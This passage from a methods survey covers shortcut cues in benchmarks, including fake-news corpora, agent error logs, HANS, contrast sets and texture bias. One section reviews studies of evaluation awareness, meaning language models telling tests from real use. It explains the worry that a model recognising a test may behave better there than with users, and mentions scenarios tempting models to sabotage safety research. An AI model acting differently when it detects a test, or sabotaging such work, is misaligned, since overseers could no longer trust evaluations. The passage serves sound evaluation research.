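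*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts: more items of a familiar but difficult kind, a changed relationship between features and labels, and items unlike any in training. If the phrase is the only feature in the chemistry example, the entire drop falls into the second part, because answers without the phrase are correct 90% of the time in the model-written source and 50% of the time in the workbook. A shortcut that fails in a new source will often appear in the second part, but so will a difference in how strictly two teams label the same answer.

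These controls help explain a drop, but they cannot find a shortcut that works equally well in the held-out source. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found such shared shortcuts in question-answering datasets. Two of the five datasets they used as outside tests ranked models by shortcut reliance less accurately than an ordinary test from the training source.

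## Benchmarks in which each source carries only one label

Most of the tests described so far need at least one source that contains both labels, and some benchmarks have no such source. When every positive item comes from one source and every negative item from another, a model can score perfectly by recognising where each item came from.

### Why comparing sources stops working

Suppose the chemistry team had taken all 500 correct answers from the workbook and all 500 faulty ones from the language model. A program's accuracy on the model-written answers would then be its hit rate, the share of faulty answers it catches. Its accuracy on the workbook answers would be its correct-rejection rate, the share of correct answers it passes. A program that scores 90% on both may be detecting errors in the chemistry, or it may be recognising the language model's prose. A gap between the two scores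 wouldn't show which, because it only reflects which kind of mistake the program makes more often. For example, a program that calls every answer faulty scores 100% on the model-written answers and 0% on the workbook answers.

In the simple model used earlier, a cue causes a gap of r·(p₁ − p₂), where r is the share of items on which the model follows the cue, and p₁ and p₂ are the cue's accuracies in the two sources. Here the cue is the source itself, which always gives the right label, so both accuracies are 1 and the gap is zero for any r. Comparing items within one source doesn't work either, because it requires cue-conflicting items, such as a correct answer written by the language model, and the benchmark has none. The team also can't hold out a source, because the remaining training items would all have the same label.

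### The ISOT fake-news corpus

In ISOT, the corpus that Verma audited, each source carries only one label. Its 21,417 genuine articles come from Reuters, and its other 23,481 articles come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A rule for identifying Reuters articles would give the same answer on every article as a rule for identifying true ones, so no score calculated from the corpus can distinguish the two rules, even if more articles of the same kind are added.

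Verma reports most results as F1, with fake articles as the positive class. Precision, P, is the share of articles marked fake that really are fake. Recall, R, is another name for the hit rate. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Verma's first restricted-input predictor used only each article's subject field and had an F1 of 1.000. Genuine articles always have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones always have one of six others, so the field is enough to determine every label.

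Verma then hid the subject field and trained a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in each article. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, which makes it look like the main cue. The results suggest otherwise:

| What the classifier was given | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and body | 0.9935 |
| Duplicate articles removed | 0.9865 |
| "Reuters" removed | 0.9886 |
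| Duplicates and "Reuters" removed | 0.9814 |
| The same, with only 543 training articles | 0.9334 |
| The same, without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.9263 |
| The same, titles only | 0.9265 |

Removing both the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the classifier's score by only 1.21 points, so it could evidently use other words in place of "Reuters". Removing the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered the score by only another 5.5 points. Many of those words reflect publishing habits. "Said" and the names of weekdays are typical of newswire reports, while "video", "featured" and "getty" (a photo agency) are typical of web pages. Verma concludes that the cue is a whole style of writing, which deleting words can't remove. Subject matter probably contributes too, since the 20 strongest words include "obama", "hillary" and "gop".

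The result with 543 articles, 2% of the training data, is weaker evidence by itself because a classifier can learn some legitimate tasks, such as sorting articles by topic, from a few hundred examples. The result is suspicious here because judging whether a news report is true usually requires facts from outside the report, which this classifier did not have.

### New topics, later dates and another corpus

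No source contained both labels, so Verma had to change something other than the source between training and test. In the topic test, the training data combined Reuters reports on US politics with three categories of fake news, and the test data combined Reuters world news with the other three. Another test used the latest articles. Verma ran both tests with the linear classifier that had done best in validation and with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that takes word order and context into account.

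| Test set | Share fake | Linear: F1 | Linear: AUC | DistilBERT: F1 | DistilBERT: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9872 | 0.2592 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9993 | 0.9922 | 1.0000 |

Testing on later articles made little difference. Testing on new topics lowered F1 sharply, although both classifiers still ranked most fake articles above most genuine ones. Every genuine article in the topic test still came from Reuters, so a classifier that recognised the agency's style would also have kept much of its ranking ability. The ranking is therefore not evidence that the classifiers had learned to judge truth.

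To test without this cue, Verma used the 1,267 short political statements in the LIAR test set. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated all of the statements, so there is no separate publisher for each label. Three classifiers trained on ISOT reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. Verma notes that the change in length may have contributed to the failure, since the statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415. Haroon found a similar failure when testing a model trained on ISOT on WELFake. Length is a less likely explanation there because both corpora consist of news articles.

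### How much of the drop comes from the class prior?

In the topic test, the linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points, from 0.9905 to 0.8067. The share of fake articles also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%, and F1 depends on that share. Let π be the share of fake articles, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of genuine articles that the classifier marks as fake. Then

F1 = 2πh / (πh + (1 − π)a + π).

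On the random split, the classifier missed 44 of 3,580 fake articles and raised 24 false alarms on 4,186 genuine ones, so h was 98.8% and a was 0.6%. On the new topics, h was 95.0%, and the published precision implies that a was about 5.5%. Because the false-alarm rate was almost ten times higher and genuine articles now outnumbered fake ones by more than seven to one, the classifier raised about 530 false alarms alongside about 1,250 hits, and precision fell to 70%.

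To remove the effect of the class prior, Verma kept all of the roughly 1,310 fake articles in the topic test and drew about 1,540 of the 9,710 genuine ones at random, which restored the fake share to 46.1%. With fewer genuine articles, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% produces only about 84 false alarms. F1 rose to 0.9427, averaged over 20 draws. Matching the prior thus recovered 13.6 of the 18.4 points, leaving 4.8.

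Verma attributes most of the fall to the class prior and a badly placed decision threshold. But this split depends on the order of the steps. The formula also gives the F1 that the classifier would have had if fake articles had become rarer and its error rates had stayed the same:

| | Error rates from the random split | Error rates from the new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 46.1% fake | 0.9905 | 0.9427 |
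| 11.9% fake | 0.9730 | 0.8067 |

With the old error rates, the change in class prior lowers the score by fewer than two points. The drop is 13.6 points only because the classifier had also started to raise many more false alarms. Each change makes the other's effect larger, so neither figure is the effect of the prior by itself.

With the test's own mix of real and fake articles, the best possible threshold for the new topics would have given an F1 of 0.8887. Of the 18 points lost, therefore, roughly two come from the rarity of fake articles, eight from poorer ranking and eight from the threshold. Finding the best threshold in practice would require labelled articles on the new topics.

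Verma measures the real loss of discrimination by average precision, which fell by 5.2 points, from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each fake article when the articles are ranked by score. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but it does depend on the class prior, and a random ranking scores about 0.461 on the first test set and 0.119 on the second. AUC, which depends on neither, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The classifier therefore put about 13 in 1,000 pairs of fake and genuine articles in the wrong order, compared with less than one before. This loss is real but much smaller than one would infer from the fall in F1.

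### DistilBERT's larger loss

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but worse on new topics, where it caught 99.9% of the fake articles but also marked about 77% of the genuine ones as fake. Matching the class prior raised its F1 only from 0.26 to 0.69, because the threshold was still wrong. It also ranked articles less accurately, putting 35 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order. Its average precision varied considerably over five training runs, but even the best result, 0.923, was below the linear classifier's 0.9475.

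Nothing in the training data indicated a problem. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on its validation set, which covered the same topics as its training set. A team choosing between the two classifiers by validation score would have picked DistilBERT.

Verma thinks the larger model used its extra capacity to learn the publishers' style more precisely. This explanation fits the results, but Verma also removed punctuation and digits from the linear classifier's text and left them in DistilBERT's. Verma regards this as an advantage for DistilBERT. It was one on the random split, but it may have hurt DistilBERT on new topics, since punctuation can also reveal a publisher. Training DistilBERT on text without punctuation and digits would show how much of its drop in performance on new topics came from them.

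### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Safety researchers want to measure it because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than with its users. A benchmark needs transcripts of both, and each source almost always has a single label. For example, exam questions from MMLU are labelled as tests, and people's conversations with a chatbot are labelled as real use. These sources also differ in format, which a classifier can use to separate them.

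In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from the opening messages of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two kinds of prompt, so length could not give the answer away. She then added two kinds of prompt that break the link between format and label. For real use in benchmark format, a language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in casual format, she used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark about conversations. A second probe, the paired one, learned from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

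| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format (MuTual) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use in casual format (ShareGPT) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use in benchmark format (rewritten ShareGPT) | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format almost perfectly. The probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, so formal language was not the reason.

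Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that it learned whether a prompt belongs to a test. The design rules out a probe that relies on format alone, but not one that recognises sources, because each of the four groups still has its own source and only one label. Such a probe could learn that MuTual dialogues and real exam questions are tests, while ShareGPT messages and exam questions written by the rewriting model are not. The perfect score on MuTual makes this plausible, because the first line of a dialogue seems to contain little evidence of a test. Both probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as real use. A probe that had learned a general concept of testing would probably have flagged at least some of them.

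*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked language models directly whether Devbunova's prompts were tests, so the models had no chance to learn the four sources first. The best of 32 models reached an AUC of 0.622, compared with a best result of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Devbunova had probed, fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Some of the decline may have occurred because the prompts are shorter and contain less evidence than a whole conversation. But several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, as the standard probe had done.

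### How EvalDetectBench chose its transcripts

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark from complete transcripts. To include tests that developers currently use, they added benchmarks from the reports that accompany new models. For deployment, meaning real use, they looked for more varied sources than earlier work.

| Label | Source | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
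| Evaluation | Five benchmarks for agents, such as SWE-bench Verified | 98 |
| Evaluation | Nine benchmarks with shorter tasks, such as GPQA Diamond | 150 |
| Evaluation | Fifteen chat-style test sets from an earlier benchmark | 165 |
| Deployment | DataClaw, mostly logs that users of coding agents had shared | 115 |
| Deployment | Chats that people had posted publicly | 56 |
| Deployment | Ten smaller sources | 162 |

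There are 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts. A few of the labels are debatable. The deployment set includes 20 prompts from people who were trying to make a model misbehave, which is a kind of test. Prompts from the Real Toxicity Prompts dataset appear under both labels.

The mixture also contains a simple cue, because agents produced 44% of the deployment transcripts but 24% of the evaluation ones. A rule that labels every agent transcript "deployment" and every chat "evaluation" would be right 62% of the time and have an AUC of 0.60. Always answering "evaluation" would be right 55% of the time. The 12 language models that Li and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, so this cue alone cannot explain their results. Reporting results separately for chats and agent transcripts would remove the cue, since both types occur under both labels.

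A less obvious cue is the model that wrote the transcript. For the agent benchmarks, Li and colleagues had each tested model produce its own evaluation transcripts, while the deployment transcripts came from many models. A model could therefore score better by recognising its own writing. To test whether the writer matters, they had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the judge answered "evaluation". The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in these scores, and all six judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Judges showed little sign of treating their own family's transcripts differently, so the writer's style seems to matter more than self-recognition.

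Li and colleagues recommend taking deployment transcripts from the same model family as the judge. Where that is impossible, they group the deployment transcripts by the model family that wrote them and by type (chat or agent), and standardise the scores within each group. They then rescale these scores to the average and spread of the judge's own family, and mix 10% of the result with 90% of the original score. This raised AUC by three to seven points and brought it closer to the AUC with same-family transcripts.

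Part of that gain may be an artefact of tied scores. A judge answers at most five questions, so a score can take only six values and many transcripts tie. A tie between an evaluation and a deployment transcript counts as half a success in the AUC. The adjustment changes only the deployment scores, so even a tiny downward shift turns a tie into a full success. This would also explain why nearly all the improvement in the ranking of the judges appeared with a weight of only 5%. The adjustment also deals only with who wrote the deployment transcripts, so the tasks still come from different sources for each label.

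### Collecting both labels in each source

Medical researchers ran into the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), most systems for detecting the disease in chest X-rays were built on images of COVID-19 patients from new public collections and images of other patients from older ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this design with 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Their networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

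DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding and point out that unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular remedy, does not work here. The method trains a model to use only features that do not reveal an item's source. If source and label always coincide, any feature that reveals the label also reveals the source, so the method would discard the signs of disease along with the surface cues.

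Networks trained on a second dataset also did badly on outside images, even though its positive and negative images both came from the region around Valencia in Spain and the same research team had published them. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

The more reliable remedy is to collect both labels within each source. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. For fake news, Verma proposes comparing an outlet's sound articles with those it later corrected or retracted. Researchers can then measure AUC within each source, where recognising the source does not help. Label proportions should also be similar across sources, or a model can still gain accuracy on the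 pooled data by recognising the source.

Some sources can carry only one label. A log of real use, for example, cannot also be a test. Researchers can still pair the sources by giving both the same tasks, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took logs of real work that staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each log, and the researchers ran those tasks again in a test environment, where another model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands. They then showed models one transcript of each kind and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

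When the test transcripts instead showed scenarios designed to tempt a model into sabotaging safety research, every model identified them as tests more often. The environment was the same, so the models must have recognized the tests from the scenarios. Without the paired tasks, the researchers could not have separated cues in the scenario from cues in the environment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real logs, while each judge had produced its own test transcripts. For most judges, the real logs and test transcripts therefore still came from different models, and the results from EvalDetectBench suggest that this can affect the judges' answers.

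Rewriting can introduce a similar difference. In Devbunova's data, a language model rewrote the real requests as exam questions but left the actual exam questions unchanged, so any trace of the rewriting indicated real use. If the same model also rewrote the exam questions, traces of its writing style would appear under both labels.

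## Testing whether a model uses a cue

A cue may have no effect on a model's answers even if it predicts every label in a benchmark. For example, Xu and Gao's word classifier used wording to find every faulty step in the ALFAgent logs, but GPT-4.1 may or may not have used the same wording. Researchers can test this by editing items to change the cue but not the correct answer, then checking whether the model's answers change.

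Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for editing the cue, because its explanation can omit a cue that affected its answer. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six older language models choose the better of two texts and explain their choice. They labelled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped these invented dates without changing the texts. On pairs of creative texts, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, yet the dates never appeared in its explanations. Qwen3-235B shifted by about 30 points on both creative texts and factual answers, but the dates appeared in 57% of its explanations for the factual answers and only 5% for the creative texts.

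### Changing the cue and keeping the answer

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made a simple edit of this kind. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and planted one actor's name in some of the positive training reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. They replaced the original actors' names in test reviews with these names, which doesn't change whether a review is favourable. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when they inserted the name planted in negative training reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when they inserted the name planted in positive ones.

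Replacing a name with any other name might confuse the model, so Eshuijs and colleagues also tried random names. Compared with a random name, the negative actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points and raised it on negative reviews by 16.6 points, which confusion alone would not have done.

With only two labels, a model that gets an edited item wrong has necessarily given the answer the cue points to. With 30 possible answers, as in the ALFAgent logs, it may be wrong in some other way. Xu and Gao therefore count how often the answer moves with the cue. Let f(X) be the model's answer to item X, c(X) the answer the cue points to, and τ(X) the edited item. D is the set of items on which the model originally gave the cue's answer and the edit moved the cue. The follow rate is

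F = (number of items in D for which f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X))) / (number of items in D).

Suppose a model picks the last step with written reasoning in 80 of 100 logs. The researchers add reasoning to later steps, and in 60 of those 80 logs the model now picks the new last step. The follow rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. It excludes the 20 logs where the model didn't pick the cue's step before the change.

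A high follow rate is good evidence that a model relies on the cue. A low rate is ambiguous, because the edit may have disrupted the model's rule without making it choose the new step. Accuracy should fall in that case, so researchers also need to report the change in accuracy. But added text can also lower accuracy by distracting a model that never used the cue. To estimate that effect, researchers can make a control edit, which adds similar text without moving the cue, or apply the original edit to a restricted-input predictor that cannot see the cue.

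### Where the reasoning stops in ALFAgent

ALFAgent plays text games in which it must, for example, find a book and put it on a sofa. The benchmark's builders inserted an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. In 310 of the 311 logs, the faulty step is the last one with written reasoning. The remaining log has no reasoning. A program can therefore find the faulty step in 99.7% of the logs by picking the last step with reasoning, without analyzing the text.

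To see whether language models use this cue, Xu and Gao gave several edited versions of the logs to three models that had not been trained for the task:

| Version of the logs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Field names removed | 57.2% | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| All reasoning removed | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| Generic sentence in each empty reasoning field after the error | 61.1% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
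| Task-related reasoning in each of those fields | 54.7% | 48.2% | not run |

Accuracy collapsed without the reasoning, so the models clearly use it. But deleting the reasoning removes the evidence of the mistake along with any cue, so this version is a poor test of cue reliance. The last two versions are better because they extend the reasoning to step 30 without moving the error. Of the 536 correct answers the three models gave at the old stopping point, only one moved to step 30 with the generic sentence. With task-related reasoning, none of 361 did.

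With the task-related reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro had written this reasoning as 6,540 single sentences, each giving a purpose for the action at that step. It was not told which step was faulty or shown that step's reasoning. An automatic check confirmed that no sentence contained words such as "error" or "loop", and Xu and Gao found one minor fault in the 72 sentences they read. The word classifier also lost 9.0 points with the same text, although it processes each step separately and cannot detect where the reasoning stops. Losses of this size are therefore not evidence that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 used the stopping point. GPT-4.1's results also improved on 15 logs and worsened on 28, so some of its loss may be noise.

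### Judges trained on the labels

The results were very different for models trained on the benchmark's own labels. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to name the faulty step, training each one twice. They tested each model only on tasks that were not in its training data.

| Fine-tuned model | Original logs | Task-related reasoning added | Loss in points | Answers that moved to step 30 |
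|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, first run | 100.0% | 2.3% | 97.7 | 26 of 310 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, second run | 99.7% | 0.6% | 99.0 | 0 of 309 |
| Qwen3-8B, first run | 99.7% | 64.0% | 35.7 | 7 of 309 |
| Qwen3-8B, second run | 99.7% | 68.8% | 30.9 | 7 of 309 |

On a leaderboard, these models would beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. The smaller one had scored 5.5% before training.

The fine-tuned models' losses of 31 to 99 points show that they are sensitive to where the reasoning stops. Their follow rates in the last column, between 0% and 8.4%, would alone suggest that they, like GPT-4.1, almost ignore it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points from the same added text. The word classifier lost 9.0 points, which is also far below the smallest loss in the table.

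The follow rate is low partly because the formula counts only exact matches. In the 1.5B model's first run, 304 correct answers became wrong after the edit, and 216 of those changed to step 29, one step before the one that would have counted. The edit may also have erased the cue instead of moving it. In the original logs, the last step with reasoning comes just before a series of steps without any. After the edit, every step has reasoning, so a model that had learned to use the first empty field would no longer have that cue.

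As a control, Xu and Gao added the generic sentence to every step before the error, which leaves the stopping point in place. Neither of the two models from the second training run lost accuracy under this control. When the sentence came after the error, the 1.5B model lost 59.2 points, so the sentence's position matters, not its wording. The control is less informative for the 8B model, which lost only 1.3 points when the sentence came after the error. The main evidence for that model is the loss from task-related reasoning, which Xu and Gao did not try adding before the error.

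The generic sentence did, however, change a few of the 8B model's answers from right to wrong. All 45 of these answers, across both training runs, moved to the step immediately after the error. That step had been the first one without reasoning, so the answers still depended on where the reasoning had originally stopped.

### Rewording the faulty step

The wording of the faulty step is also a cue in these logs, but it has no position and therefore no follow rate. To test this cue, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, at the step before it. If a model relies on the exact wording, its accuracy should fall only when the faulty step is paraphrased.

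On the 285 logs with an earlier step to use as a control, GPT-4.1 scored 61.1% with the original text, 62.5% with the faulty step paraphrased and 59.3% with the earlier step paraphrased. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 58% and 59% on all three versions. Chance could explain all of these changes. The scores of the two fine-tuned models that took this test changed by less than one point, which fits the other evidence that they had learned where the reasoning stops.

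This is only weak evidence that the models ignore wording. Xu and Gao judged 56 of 60 paraphrases equivalent in meaning to the originals and the other four slightly different, but the paraphrasing left much of the cue intact. The word classifier, without retraining, still found the faulty step in 273 of the 285 logs. The paraphrases also keep the original claims. In one log, the agent decides that a CD will do in place of a mobile phone, and a model could recognise that mistake however it was phrased.

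Comparing errors within the original logs is a better test of whether a model uses the most conspicuous phrases. In 53 logs, the faulty step openly mentions repetition, usually by beginning with "Repetitive loop". A model that relied on such phrases should find these errors easily. GPT-4.1 found 8 of the 53, compared with 175 of the 257 other errors that came with reasoning.

### Test sets in which the cue fails

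Instead of editing existing items, researchers can write new ones on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference. Their test set, HANS, targets three rules that work on most of MultiNLI but are not valid:

| Rule | First sentence | Wrongly inferred sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
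| A sentence implies any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A sentence implies any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates so that the rules gave the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always correct where the rules were right. Where the rules were wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. As in the comparison of items within one source, the difference between the two halves measures cue reliance if both halves are equally hard. To check this, McCoy and colleagues tested paid online workers, who answered correctly on 75% of the pairs where the rules were right and 77% of those where they were wrong. A difference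 in difficulty therefore cannot explain the models' low scores.

HANS was harder overall than MultiNLI, on which similar workers had scored 92%. People also make mistakes on some HANS sentences, though three linguists averaged 97%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination the templates allowed.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data led the models to do very well on HANS, except for a model that ignores word order, which still failed where order mattered. A high score after such training is weaker evidence than a high score without it. In one experiment, the training data included passive sentences that did not imply the sentence they were paired with, but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply their paired sentence, probably because it had learned to answer "no" for passives.

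*Contrast sets* reverse the edit. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, changed test items just enough to alter the correct answer and left any surface cues in place as far as possible. Replacing "once" with "before", for example, can reverse the order of two events in a sentence that otherwise stays the same. A model that relies on the rest of the wording will repeat its old answer and be wrong. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, and the scores of strong models fell on all of them. On four datasets they also tested themselves, making sure that nobody answered items they had written:

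| Dataset | Model: original | Model: edited | People: original | People: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (opinions of films) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On IMDb, people did as well on the edited reviews as on the originals, so the model probably didn't lose nearly ten points because the edited reviews were harder. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so almost half of the model's loss may come from harder or less clear items.

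Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency can't be higher than accuracy, so it needs a baseline. On a test of sentence structure, a parser scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time. It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both versions. In phrases like "demanded talks with", it seems to have had a fixed preference for linking "with" to one of the earlier words, whatever came next.

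Good results on a contrast set are weaker evidence than bad ones, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A model that passes may still rely on a cue the editors did not think of.

### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test uses images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. An automatic technique called style transfer produced 1,280 such images in 16 categories. If a viewer gives the shape's category n_s times and the texture's category n_t times, the shape bias is

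n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks recognised, but they noted that many of the combined images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test images favoured texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it carried over colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The test also measures which cue a model follows when two conflict, and a model may prefer a cue without needing it.

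Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on each cue by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. With 36 smaller squares, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With better training, the same architecture kept 62% in the 36-square test, so the weakness is not built into the architecture.

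They also measured how much texture and shape their edits left. Smoothing left about half of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. The shape edit was therefore much stronger than the texture edit, which exaggerates the contrast between 28% and 80%. Shuffling also creates edges between the squares, unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so some of the loss may come from the images being unusual.

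The scoring also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers count. When standard networks could choose any label they knew, they averaged 4% on shapes and 21% on textures, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When only a preselected set of labels counted, the same networks averaged 20% and 30% on the same images, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. People also agreed poorly about the textures. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

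Kim and colleagues offer a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which uses clean shape and texture images from 20 categories that people recognise easily. It scores sensitivity to each cue separately, as the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the model's full list of guesses. Separate scores avoid a misleading result with compressed networks, which store their numbers less precisely. As compression increases, the old shape bias score rises even though sensitivity to both shape and texture falls. But Kim and colleagues validated the new test largely by checking that training methods had the expected effects, which is weaker than testing it on models with a known bias. The test also shows each cue by itself, so it measures whether a model can use the cue but not whether the cue would override other evidence.

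Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, controlled the bias by building it in. They laid one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object in training. They then trained simple classifiers on features from several image models and tested them on photographs where texture and object disagreed:

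| Texture matches object in training | Correct object chosen | Texture's object chosen | Accuracy with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The third column serves as a follow rate, and the last column is a control. In the 75% row, the classifiers still recognised objects nearly as well as before after the texture was removed, so they made more mistakes mainly because the texture overrode what they had learned about the objects. When the texture was perfectly reliable, they also learned less about the objects themselves.

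Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on images with an uninformative texture, then on images where the texture was highly informative. After one pass through the second set, accuracy on conflicting photographs fell from 30.5% to 4.7%. As with the fine-tuned ALFAgent models, brief training on data whose labels a cue predicts was enough to make the networks rely on that cue.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

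Swapping a name or a date changes little else in a text. Attributes such as tone and length are harder to edit, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the whole text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how this can go wrong when testing reward models. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typing errors, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, and in one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the scores before and after the rewrite would have attributed the increase to the change of first letter.

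Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the typing errors, and in the example it also scored −5.6. If R is the reward model's score, the estimated effect of an attribute on texts that originally had it is the average of

R(text with the attribute removed and restored) − R(text with the attribute removed).

Both texts have now been through the rewriting model, so the corrections it usually makes cancel out. In the example, the difference is zero, which is the correct value. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

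The method works if the unwanted changes do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and if they affect the score independently of the attribute. The first condition may not always hold. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated the quality of direct rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. A second model gave 9.4 and 8.4. If removing an attribute tends to damage other parts of the text and adding it does not, the errors will not cancel.

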